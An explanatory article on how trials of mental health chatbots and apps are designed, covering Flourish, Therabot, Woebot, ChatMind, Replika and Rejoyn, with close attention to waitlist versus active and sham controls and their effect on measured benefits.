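Flourish Science has entered two further studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, and they show what a public registry adds. The entry for the first, an online study, gives a start date of 31 October 2024, when the campus trial was still running. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Longitudinal Well-Being Study*, the company planned to recruit 200 students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The comparison group addresses the main objection to the campus trial because its members would receive mental health resources every week and reflect on how to apply them to their own lives. This is an active control, though reading the resources may be less appealing than talking to Sunnie. The company also planned a final survey three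 months after the initial six weeks.

The entry names six primary outcomes, including depression, anxiety and stress (MedPath, *Longitudinal Well-Being Study*). It gives an end date of December 2024, but its status was still "not yet recruiting" long afterwards, and it contains no results. The company may have dropped the plan or run the study without updating the entry. Outsiders can't tell which, but they at least know to ask. If the plan had existed only as a private AsPredicted form, nobody outside the company would have known about it.

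The other study is much larger, with a target of 2,500 students at 11 institutions, nine in the United States and one each in Canada and New Zealand. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of Student Flourishing* describes three groups: students with the app, students who use it together with a friend or relative, and students without it. The third group is labelled a waitlist in the summary but an active comparator in the detailed description. Its members keep their existing college support and are referred to the website of the charity Mental Health America. That takes far less effort than using an app for six weeks, so in practice the design is close to the 2024 waitlist comparison. The group that uses the app with a friend or relative is a more informative change, because it allows a comparison between two groups that both have the app.

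The trial repeats two old problems, late registration and too many primary outcomes. Recruitment began on 22 September 2025, but the company did not submit the entry until 21 November, according to the copy at Syfrah (2025). That was too late to meet the editors' rule, and the company could have adjusted the plan after early data had arrived. The entry lists ten primary outcomes, which defeats the purpose of having one. If the ten were independent and the app did nothing, the chance of at least one success would be 40%. Depression, anxiety and stress, which were primary outcomes in the online study, are now among twelve secondary outcomes. In the meantime, the campus trial had found no effect on any of the three.

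The trial is large enough for a stricter test. If the groups are equal and about 70% of the students stay to the end, each comparison will have nearly 600 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations even after a Bonferroni correction for ten outcomes. The registry entry gave the end of April 2026 as the completion date, and a copy of it, *Study of Student Flourishing*, still showed the trial as recruiting a week before then. The entry includes a promise to share the data and the analysis plan once the company submits a paper. No results have appeared, and a company faces no penalty if it never adds results to the registry entry for a wellbeing app.

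The company has advertised benefits beyond those in its published results. On the *Flourish* App Store page, it claims that studies led by researchers from universities including Stanford and Harvard have shown improvements in positive emotions, resilience and stress. The campus trial found no effect on stress, and its authors from Stanford and Harvard were the company's chief executive and one of its shareholders. In a May 2026 press release, Flourish Science stated that large randomised trials had demonstrated "reductions in depression and anxiety symptoms", but the campus trial found no such reductions. The claim may rest on newer data, possibly from the 2,500-student study, but the release names no trial and gives no figures.

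## Therabot: what a waitlist comparison measures

The Flourish trial compared students who had an app with students who were waiting for it. The best-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health used the same design. In March 2025, a team at Dartmouth College reported that Therabot, a chatbot the team had built, relieved symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did. The effects were roughly three times as large as those of Flourish, in people who were much less well at the start. How much of the difference between the groups was due to the chatbot depends partly on how being told to wait affects people.

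### A trial by the chatbot's makers

Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth has been developing Therabot since 2019, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The Mental Elf's appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, reports that the work took more than 100,000 hours. Therabot is a large language model with extra training on expert-curated therapy dialogues that draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Unlike the makers of wellbeing apps, the team set out to treat clinical symptoms.

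*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The team randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Only seven people dropped out of the trial. The primary outcomes were changes in symptoms at four and eight weeks.

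Dartmouth College, not a company, paid for the trial, but the people who built the chatbot also tested it. Jacobson is the senior author, and his collaborator Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, is the first author. The university may also have a financial interest, since its technology transfer office, which licenses Dartmouth inventions, has publicised the results.

About 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot. On average, they used it on 24 days, sending 260 messages and spending 6.2 hours in total, or about 15 minutes per day of use. In its summary, the team gives these figures for the first four weeks, but at least one person used Therabot on 60 days, so the count must include the follow-up. Users rated their trust in Therabot and their sense of working together with it about as highly as outpatients in other studies rated human therapists.

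Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They made 13 corrections, for instance when Therabot gave medical advice, and intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000. Safety interventions were frequent relative to the number of users, at 15 for about 100 people. The waitlist had no equivalent because its members had no chatbot to confide in. The trial tested Therabot together with its human monitors, so a company that releases a similar chatbot without them can't rely on the result. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health on its own.

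### From 51% to 3.7 points

The most widely repeated result is an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, alongside reductions of 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Dartmouth announced these figures in 2025 and was still using them in July 2026, in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). They measure how much the Therabot group changed from the beginning of the trial to the end. The 2025 announcement gave no figures for the waitlist group, although the purpose of a randomised trial is to compare the two groups.

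The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Over eight weeks, scores fell by 7.93 points among Therabot users and by 4.22 points on the waitlist, a difference of 3.7 points. The waitlist group improved 53% as much as the Therabot users. If 7.93 points is a 51% reduction, Therabot users started at about 15.5, and a waitlist group that started at the same level would have improved by 27%.

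| Condition (participants who had it) | Difference at 4 weeks, in standard deviations | Difference at 8 weeks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (142) | about 0.58 (3.5 points) | about 0.62 (3.7 points) |
| Generalised anxiety (116) | 0.84 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| High risk of an eating disorder (89) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The depression figures in the table are the difference in points divided by the spread of the changes, about 6 points. The other rows give published d values. Dividing by a different spread can give a different effect size, so the table doesn't show that Therabot works better for anxiety than for depression.

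Doctors conventionally treat a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, and the average person on the waitlist came within a point of it by week eight.

Multiple testing is less of a problem here than in the Flourish trial. Three conditions at two time points make six tests, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0083. Both anxiety results are below it (p = 0.001 and 0.003). The result for weight concerns is narrowly below it at four weeks (p = 0.008) but above it at eight (p = 0.027). If the 142 people with depression were split about evenly between the groups, the p-values for depression calculated from the averages are below 0.001. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the results as a whole.

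### What the difference contains

*Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) lists five reasons people in a trial can improve: the treatment itself, the attention and hope that come with any treatment, spontaneous recovery, regression to the mean, and unrelated events in their lives. Regression to the mean is a statistical effect that occurs here because people tend to answer an advertisement for a depression study when they feel worse than usual, so their next score will probably be better whatever they do.

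The last three affect both groups, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one group's improvement from the other's. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a consensus statement on trial design, reaches the same view: the statement credits waitlists with controlling for the natural course of an illness and regression to the mean, but not for placebo effects. With each letter standing for a number of points, and assuming that the parts simply add up, the sums are:

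- Chatbot group's improvement = C + A + E + P + R
- Waitlist group's improvement = R − W
- Difference = C + A + E + P + W

R is the recovery that would have happened anyway. C is the effect of the chatbot's content, such as its CBT exercises. A is the effect of attention. Therabot users had six hours of conversation and a daily prompt, and some had contact with staff. The Mental Elf notes that the researchers tried to plan equal contact with both groups, but such contact could not give the waitlist group anything close to six hours of conversation.

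E is the effect of expectation. The participants had volunteered for a trial of an AI therapist, and those who got one had reason to expect it to help. P is the wish to please the researchers, which can influence any questionnaire when people know which group they are in. It may also lead people on the waitlist to report worse symptoms, to show that they still need the help they hope to get later.

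W is any improvement that people on the waitlist miss because researchers have told them to wait. It adds to the chatbot's apparent benefit even though the chatbot didn't cause it. The trial measures only the total, so the 3.7 points could be 3 points from the content and 0.7 from everything else, or the reverse.

In a drug trial, the attention participants receive is separate from the drug and can bias the results, but in a chatbot trial it can be part of the treatment. Heinz and colleagues intended Therabot to provide the general benefits of therapy as well as specific techniques, as they explain in a passage quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). For a companion chatbot, the feeling that someone is listening may be most of what the product offers. Researchers can fairly credit the chatbot with that benefit in a waitlist trial,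 but the trial can't show whether a diary or a different chatbot would have provided it equally well.

### Whether waiting holds people back

The suspicion that waiting itself has an effect comes from trials of psychotherapy for depression. Furukawa and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, combined 49 trials of CBT with 2,730 participants. A nocebo is the opposite of a placebo, in that people do worse because of what they expect. The review was a network meta-analysis, which compares two conditions through a third when few trials compare them directly. If some trials test CBT against a waitlist and others test it against no treatment, researchers can compare the waitlist with no treatment by looking at how each did against CBT.

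The odds that a patient would respond were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7). If 20% of people on a waitlist respond, that ratio implies 42% with no treatment. Neither group gets treatment during the trial, but only those on the waitlist have been promised it. The evidence was weak, however, because the trials were too low in quality for the planned checks on high-quality studies, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for publication bias.

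*Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021), a later network meta-analysis with more data, found a smaller difference. It covered 123 studies with 12,596 participants. The odds of response were 1.93 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist (1.30 to 2.86), 2.03 times as high with a psychological placebo and 2.66 times as high with a placebo pill. If 20% of people respond on a waitlist, about 33% would respond with no treatment and 40% with a placebo pill.

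Researchers have suggested several explanations. *The Other Side of the Coin*, a review of nocebo effects in psychotherapy, discusses the idea that patients may give up their own ways of coping because they expect proper help. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the protocol for a trial that tests the effect of the waitlist itself, reports that some people who had to wait in a smoking trial decided to put off quitting. Others may resent the delay and stop trying, which *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* calls "resentful demoralization". The alcohol protocol suggests that the effect may be weaker online, where the Therabot trial found its participants. It also notes that taking part in a study can make people in a control group change more than they otherwise would, which would work in the opposite direction.

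People on a waitlist can improve even if waiting holds them back, because in the sums above the waitlist improves whenever R is larger than W. Tong and colleagues believe they have refuted the nocebo idea. They examined the control groups in 107 trials of digital treatments for depression and found that people on waitlists improved by 0.29 standard deviations. But if those people would have improved by 0.5 standard deviations without the promise of treatment, waiting held them back. For the same reason, the considerable improvement in Therabot's waitlist group doesn't show that W is zero.

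### How effects shrink against stronger comparisons

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared 333 trials that used either a waitlist or ordinary care as the control. Therapy had an effect size of 0.95 against a waitlist and 0.63 against ordinary care, and the gap remained after adjusting for type of therapy, patients and recruitment. Nearly all of the gap came from the control patients, who improved by 0.64 with ordinary care but only 0.37 on a waitlist, while patients receiving therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial.

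This result doesn't prove that waiting is harmful, since ordinary care may include some real treatment. But in an earlier network meta-analysis, the same group estimated the difference between a waitlist and ordinary care at 0.29, about the same as the difference between antidepressants and placebo. Using a waitlist instead of ordinary care as the control in a depression trial can therefore increase a treatment's apparent effect by about as much as an antidepressant improves on placebo. Cuijpers and colleagues advise researchers to stop using waitlists in these trials.

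Their analysis excluded treatments without human support, so it provides little evidence about fully automated apps. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 app trials and found an average effect of 0.28 on depression and 0.26 on anxiety. Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* reports that 60% of these trials used an inactive control such as a waitlist, 23% a placebo app and 11% usual care. The effect on depression was larger against inactive controls than against placebo apps or usual care, which The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* describes as a possible "digital placebo effect", a benefit from simply using an app. For anxiety, the difference appeared only in trials that mainly targeted anxiety.

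*Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* covers fewer trials but gives separate figures for each type of control. The table includes its results for mindfulness apps alongside the others.

| Treatment for depression | Compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy with human support | Waitlist | 0.95 |
| Therapy with human support | Usual care | 0.63 |
| Mindfulness apps for young people | Nothing during the trial | 0.36 |
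| Mindfulness apps for young people | Another activity | 0.27 |
| Mental health apps | All control groups, mostly inactive | 0.28 |
| Mental health apps | Face-to-face or web-based treatment | −0.08 |

The rows for young people are based on three and two trials, respectively, and their margins of error overlap widely. The last row is based on eight comparisons with face-to-face therapy. If larger trials confirmed an effect near zero in that row, it would mean that the app works about as well as a therapist.

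Therapy's effect on depression is a third smaller when the comparison group gets ordinary care instead of a waitlist. If the same were true of Therabot, its effect would fall from 3.7 points to about 2.5. This estimate is rough because Therabot differs from those therapies. It also differs from most of the apps in the pooled trials. Only 5% of them had a chatbot, and those had larger effects on depression than the rest. Therabot's participants also had more severe symptoms than the unselected volunteers in many app trials, so they had more room to improve.

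Waitlists are still common. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, they made up 60 of 167 comparison groups, more than any other type. In *Digital health interventions for mental health disorders*, Crocamo, Palpella and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 pooled estimates of the effects of digital treatments. Of these, 18 used comparisons with waitlists, which they rank as the least robust type of control. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review of software meant to treat disease, identified three completed trials with a waitlist, all of products the FDA had not cleared.

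### Objections to the Dartmouth trial

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected to the glowing news coverage in a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She pointed out that the developer had tested his own product and that the control group had done nothing. She wrote that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if the listener is a friend or a pet. She also argued that people want more from therapy than relief from symptoms, such as better relationships and a deeper understanding of themselves. Michaels speaks for a profession that chatbots may compete with, but her point about the control group is still valid.

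The Mental Elf praised the design and low dropout but criticised the paper's limited discussion of the lack of blinding. It also noted that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, which matters less because random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups. The makeup of the sample is a better reason for caution, since about 60% had a university degree and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are probably more open to the idea than most patients.

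Heinz and colleagues have accepted the main criticism. In their summary of the trial, they call for future research to include an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review that calls the trial a landmark, also recommends larger trials, ideally with active comparisons, before anyone claims that such chatbots have a clinical benefit.

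Jacobson was less cautious when he told Dartmouth's news writers that the results were comparable to "gold-standard" cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so he was comparing Therabot with results from other studies, which is fair only if the control groups match. Against a waitlist, therapy has an effect of 0.95, and Therabot's effects of about 0.6 to 0.8 fall somewhat short of that. The therapy figure may be too high, because publication bias inflates the results of therapy trials. Finding out whether Therabot works as well as therapy would require a trial that randomly assigns people to Therabot or a therapist.

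### What a waitlist is good for

Despite these weaknesses, a waitlist comparison is useful in practice because it tests whether people are better off with access to the product than without it. For many of them, the alternative is no treatment. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and almost three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving neither medication nor therapy. A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to people in a long queue would want to know how they fare without it, and the waitlist is close to their real situation.

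Without the waitlist control group, the Dartmouth team might have made a more serious error and credited Therabot with all 7.93 points of improvement. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of three-arm trials that attributed 35% of the treatment effect in depression to symptoms changing on their own.

A waitlist is easier to defend ethically than withholding a treatment altogether, because everyone eventually gets the product. That promise also helps with recruitment and may encourage participants to stay. The Therabot trial lost about 3% of its participants, while the app trials in the meta-regression lost an average of 28% from their app groups and 24% from their comparison groups.

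A stronger control can also make a trial more expensive, because smaller effects take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual significance threshold, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. That is about 44 people per group for an effect of 0.6 and about 178 for an effect of 0.3, so a team that expects a stronger control to halve the effect must recruit four times as many people. For a first trial of an untried chatbot, a waitlist is a reasonable way to find out whether a larger, more expensive trial is worth running, but the result gives a company much weaker grounds for advertising that its chatbot works.

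### When people on the waitlist have chatbots too

Patients waiting for a new drug usually can't get a similar one on their own, but people on a waitlist for a chatbot can open a free one on their phones. They have already shown interest in talking to an AI about their troubles, and nobody can realistically stop them from using one.

Suppose that a company's chatbot improves mood by 4 points and a free one improves it by 3. If 40% of the waitlist use the free one, the waitlist gains 1.2 points on average and the measured difference falls from 4 to 2.8. This bias lowers the measured difference, whereas expectation and the effect of waiting raise it, and there is no reason to think that they cancel out. The bias also grows as more people use free chatbots, so the same product will appear less effective in each new trial even if it works as well as before. Researchers can at least ask everyone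 on the waitlist which chatbots they used and for how long, and report the answers with the main result.

A waitlist comparison also can't show whether a specialised chatbot works better than a free general one. Heinz and colleagues justify building a specialised chatbot by arguing that companion chatbots are engaging but haven't been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. To test that argument, researchers must compare a specialised chatbot with a general one, as Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did with ChatGPT in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*.

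The design also limits follow-up, because once the people on the waitlist receive the app, no untreated group is left for comparison. The Dartmouth results stop at eight weeks, too early to show whether the benefit lasts or whether some users come to depend on the chatbot. A longer wait would help answer both questions, but it is harder to justify to people with depression, especially if early results suggest the chatbot works.

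## Woebot, Replika and a student experiment: comparing a chatbot with something else

An active control gives the comparison group something else to do during the trial, such as keeping a diary, playing a word game or talking to another chatbot. This changes the sums for the Therabot trial. C still stands for the effect of the product's content, A for attention, E for expectation and P for the wish to please the researchers. A prime mark (′) shows that a quantity belongs to the control activity:

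- Difference = (C − C′) + (A − A′) + (E − E′) + (P − P′)

Recovery that would have happened anyway cancels as before, and the effect of being told to wait drops out because nobody is waiting. If both activities take the same time and seem equally promising, the last three brackets are close to zero and only the difference in content remains. The drawback is that any benefit from the control activity, C′, is subtracted from the product's measured benefit.

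### Two versions of Woebot

Woebot is a chatbot that takes users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in short conversations. It was originally rules-based, meaning people wrote its lines in advance and software chose among them. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, began testing a generative version, in which a large language model wrote replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, report a two-week trial with 81 adults in the generative group and 79 in the rules-based one.

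The company registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov eleven weeks before recruitment began, which satisfies the journal editors' rule. An outside research firm recruited the participants and generated the random sequence. Neither the participants nor the statistician knew which version each participant had. However, all 15 authors listed Woebot Health as their affiliation.

The blinding apparently worked. When participants guessed which version they had, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rules-based group were right. If they had only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, and half of all guesses were correct, as expected by chance. Both groups saw the same character and exercises. The company also heavily restricted the language model, using software to screen every message before the model received it and check every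 reply before the user saw it. These restrictions probably helped the blinding as well as safety, because participants might have noticed a freer chatbot immediately.

The language model improved one part of the conversation. When Woebot summarised a user's problem and asked whether it had understood, users confirmed the summary 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% with the rules-based one. But the two groups reported almost the same satisfaction (23.5 and 24.0 on a scale from 8 to 32) and sense of a bond with Woebot (3.9 in both). The generative group exchanged fewer messages, an average of 267 compared with 342. Campellone and colleagues did not recruit enough people to test these differences, so they report them without p-values.

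Both groups used a chatbot and had the same beliefs about it, so the effects of attention, expectation and the wish to please cancel almost completely when the groups are compared. Most of the effect of the content cancels too, because the exercises were identical. The design therefore isolates the effect of the generated text, but it can't show that Woebot helps anyone. The difference between the groups would be zero if both versions lowered depression by 5 points, or if neither had any effect. The trial also didn't measure symptoms.

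Its main purpose was to check safety. Company staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. They flagged four replies as undesirable, including one that told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean having a good time. Even with none of the failures listed above in 2,207 replies, their true rate could be as high as about 1 in 740, which would mean many failures in a widely used app.

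### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues compared a specialised chatbot with a general one. They assigned adults to ChatMind, which is based on solution-focused brief therapy, to ChatGPT, or to a group that only filled in the surveys. Solution-focused therapy asks people what they want to change and helps them find a small next step. For three weeks, the ChatMind group was supposed to complete three sessions a week. The ChatGPT group was asked to talk to the ordinary app equally often, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. Everyone knew which group they were in.

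The "assessment-only" group was a waitlist group, because all participants got access to ChatMind after the three weeks. Many participants may have been inclined to like ChatMind. The team recruited partly through emails and notifications in VOS, a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company, and participants' attitudes to AI therapy were very favourable at the start.

The paper is inconsistent about how many people the team randomised. The abstract gives 185, but according to the methods section, 185 enrolled and the team randomised only the 147 who completed the opening survey on time. The analysis covers 44 people in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the survey-only group. The team had planned equal groups, but chance could explain the imbalance. If the abstract is right, though, the analysis leaves out 38 people who had been assigned to a group, so it is not a full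 intention-to-treat analysis. Only 92 people answered the final survey.

| Comparison | Difference in depression score (PHQ-9, 0–27) | Effect size (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against surveys only | 2.67 points | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.006, or 0.046 after correction |
| ChatGPT against surveys only | 2.47 points | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.02, uncorrected |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | 0.19 points | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) | 0.44, or above 0.99 after correction |

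Both chatbots did better than no chatbot on this questionnaire. The p-values for ChatMind come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the two-tailed p-value. Kuta and colleagues had preregistered the one-tailed tests and a correction for eight tests. With two-tailed tests, the corrected p-value for ChatMind compared with surveys alone would be about 0.09, which is not significant. The groups did not differ significantly on a second depression scale, an anxiety scale or a wellbeing scale.

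ChatMind's advantage over ChatGPT was a fifth of a point, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The margin of error runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so either could be better than the other by nearly as much as both beat the survey-only group. A trial would need about 400 people per group to reliably detect a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. ChatGPT did have one practical advantage, in that 62% of its group completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, who had to redeem a code and then follow a fixed session format.

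If the only comparison had been a waitlist, ChatMind's maker could have announced that its therapy chatbot reduces depression by nearly half a standard deviation. That would be true of this sample, but readers would naturally credit the therapy method, and the ChatGPT group shows that people can get much the same result without it.

### Replika against word games

Replika is a companion chatbot rather than a therapy tool, so a suitable comparison is another brief phone activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults through the research platform Prolific and assigned them either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both researchers work at Princeton University, which helped fund the study, and they declare no competing interests.

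The two activities were closely matched. Both involved typing alone, and both apps offered small rewards and advertised a subscription. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots, which gave a more precise record of use than most app trials have. They also earned bonuses for regular use. As a result, the Replika group used the chatbot on an average of 6.60 days a week, and the other group played on 6.62.

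Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, satisfaction with social life or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, as preregistered. With about 77 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. The Flourish trial found an effect of 0.17 on loneliness, and Guingrich and Graziano would have needed about 550 people per group to detect one that small. Their result therefore rules out a large benefit or harm over three weeks, but not a small one.

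The groups did differ on one outcome, the wish for company, support or someone to talk to. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group scored 1.95 and 1.94 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Talking to a chatbot may make people want more company, or word games may distract them from wanting it. The difference could also be due to chance, because Guingrich and Graziano compared five outcomes at several points in time and report no correction for multiple tests for these comparisons.

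The paper puts more emphasis on the finding that participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported a greater effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). Random assignment doesn't protect this result from confounding, because participants weren't assigned to see Replika as human. Word-game players who attributed a mind to the games also reported greater effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33), so part of the pattern may reflect a habit of giving high ratings. People who saw Replika as more human scored no differently from the rest on a separate scale of satisfaction with social life.

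The control group also helped with a question about dependence. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey were still using it, compared with 40 of the 65 Wordle players. Without the Wordle group, the finding that about one in five people kept using a companion chatbot without being paid might have sounded worrying. But the participants were originally paid to try Replika, and people who seek it out may be more likely to become attached to it.

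### A fellow student, a chatbot or one sentence a day

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia included a human texting partner as one of their comparisons. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Students in the first group each texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. The second group texted Sam, a chatbot the team designed as an ideal supportive friend. The third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All three groups used the messaging app Discord and completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the study and on day 15.

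Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they also ended up less lonely than the journal writers, while Sam's users did not. The journal writers had a much lighter task than the other two groups, who exchanged eight to ten messages a day. This difference should have favoured Sam, because its users received more attention and more apparent interest from the researchers, so the lack of a benefit is more convincing. But with about 100 students in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

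Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but this didn't lead to less loneliness over the two weeks. A company with the same data could truthfully advertise that its chatbot eases negative feelings and not mention loneliness.

In the chat logs, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which doesn't fit the explanation that Sam was a poor listener. Students, however, expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. The experiment doesn't test this idea directly, because a human partner differs from a chatbot in other ways too. Petrova reports that the student pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or a coffee, and a third of the students in the human group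 exchanged contact details at the end. Some of the benefit may have come from gaining an acquaintance on campus.

Coauthors at the University of Pennsylvania helped build Sam, so this counts as a developer-involved trial, although the result went against their chatbot. Dunn, the senior author, warns against applying the result to everyone. First-year students have many chances to meet people, but an isolated older person may not have a willing stranger to text. The students also weren't especially lonely at the start, so they had little room to improve, though the texting pairs still did.

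Neither Replika nor Sam reduced loneliness compared with another activity, while Flourish appeared to reduce it slightly compared with a waitlist. The products and participants differ, so the trials don't contradict one another. But they suggest that a company claiming its product relieves loneliness should test it against more than a waitlist.

### What a sham chatbot would have to be

An active control does not remove the effect of expectation, because people who play Wordle for three weeks have no particular reason to think it will make them less lonely. Drug trials solve this problem with a placebo that looks and tastes like the drug. A sham chatbot would have to create the same expectations as the real one and also hold users' attention.

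A chatbot delivers treatment through conversation, and the conversation may itself be the treatment. Removing it leaves a different product, such as a quiz or a diary. Making it worse produces a dull chatbot, which people who have used ChatGPT will quickly recognise. Participants who realise they have the fake may feel disappointed, lose interest or rate their mood lower. This makes the real product look better than it is, much as comparing it with a waitlist does.

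Making the sham conversation pleasant creates the opposite problem, because the sham may then help people. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a crude program that mostly turned users' statements into questions. He was surprised to find people confiding in it for hours. A sham that replies politely and keeps track of what users said could give them much of what they want from a companion.

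What counts as a sham therefore depends on what the company claims. If it credits exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, the sham could be an equally warm chatbot without them. If it credits personal memory, the sham could be the same chatbot with its memory turned off. Woebot's rules-based version serves as this kind of sham for the claim that generated text makes a difference. But if a company claims that users benefit from feeling heard, the sham would have to hold a convincing conversation without making anyone feel heard, and it is hard to imagine such a chatbot.

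Even without perfect blinding, researchers can tell participants that the study compares two apps without saying which one they expect to work. They can ask everyone after the first few days how much they expect to benefit, and at the end which version they think they had, as Woebot Health did. They can also keep the statistician from knowing which group is which, though in Kuta and colleagues' trial the analysts knew. Depression trials can use trained interviewers who don't know what a participant received, but no outsider can observe how lonely someone feels. In loneliness trials, participants' knowledge of their group therefore affects the main outcome directly.

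A placebo chatbot must still respond safely to messages about suicide, so both versions need the same crisis detection and the same route to human help. Woebot Health ran every message in both groups through a classifier for worrying language and offered helplines when the classifier flagged one.

### Rejoyn and its imitation

The trial of Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, shows what a sham control involves, though Rejoyn is not a chatbot. Patients see a series of faces and try to remember the expressions, then take a short lesson based on cognitive behavioural therapy. They complete 18 sessions over six weeks while continuing to take an antidepressant. Otsuka, the drug company that markets Rejoyn, compared it with a sham app in a trial called Mirai. The sham app showed emotionally neutral shapes instead of faces and left out the lessons. The FDA (2024) published the company's summary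 of the results when it cleared the app for sale.

The company screened 1,034 people to find 386 who qualified. Staff saw them remotely every two weeks and telephoned them in the weeks between. Independent interviewers who didn't know which group each patient was in rated them on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale (MADRS), which runs from 0 to 60. Otsuka's project received funding in September 2020, began in February 2021 and reached its main completion date in October 2022, according to the trial's protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*. Clearance followed in March 2024, three and a half years after the funding. A chatbot company might replace its underlying model several times in that period.

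| Measure at six weeks | Improvement with Rejoyn | Improvement with sham | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRS, primary analysis (354 people) | 9.03 | 7.25 | 1.78 | 0.057 |
| MADRS, everyone randomised (386) | 8.78 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.021 |
| PHQ-9, everyone randomised (386) | 6.93 | 5.15 | 1.78 | 0.001 |

The trial narrowly missed its primary outcome, for which the company had set a significance threshold of 0.049. The primary analysis left out people who never completed a session or had no later interview. An intention-to-treat analysis of everyone randomised gave a significant result, as did the PHQ-9, but the company had agreed to judge the trial by the primary analysis. The PHQ-9 also relies on patients' own answers, so it is more sensitive to any failure of blinding.

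The sham group improved 80% as much as the Rejoyn group in the primary analysis. Dividing the difference of 1.78 points by the spread of the changes gives an effect size of about 0.2. The trial had fewer than half the people needed to detect an effect that small reliably. By week 10 the difference had fallen to about one point.

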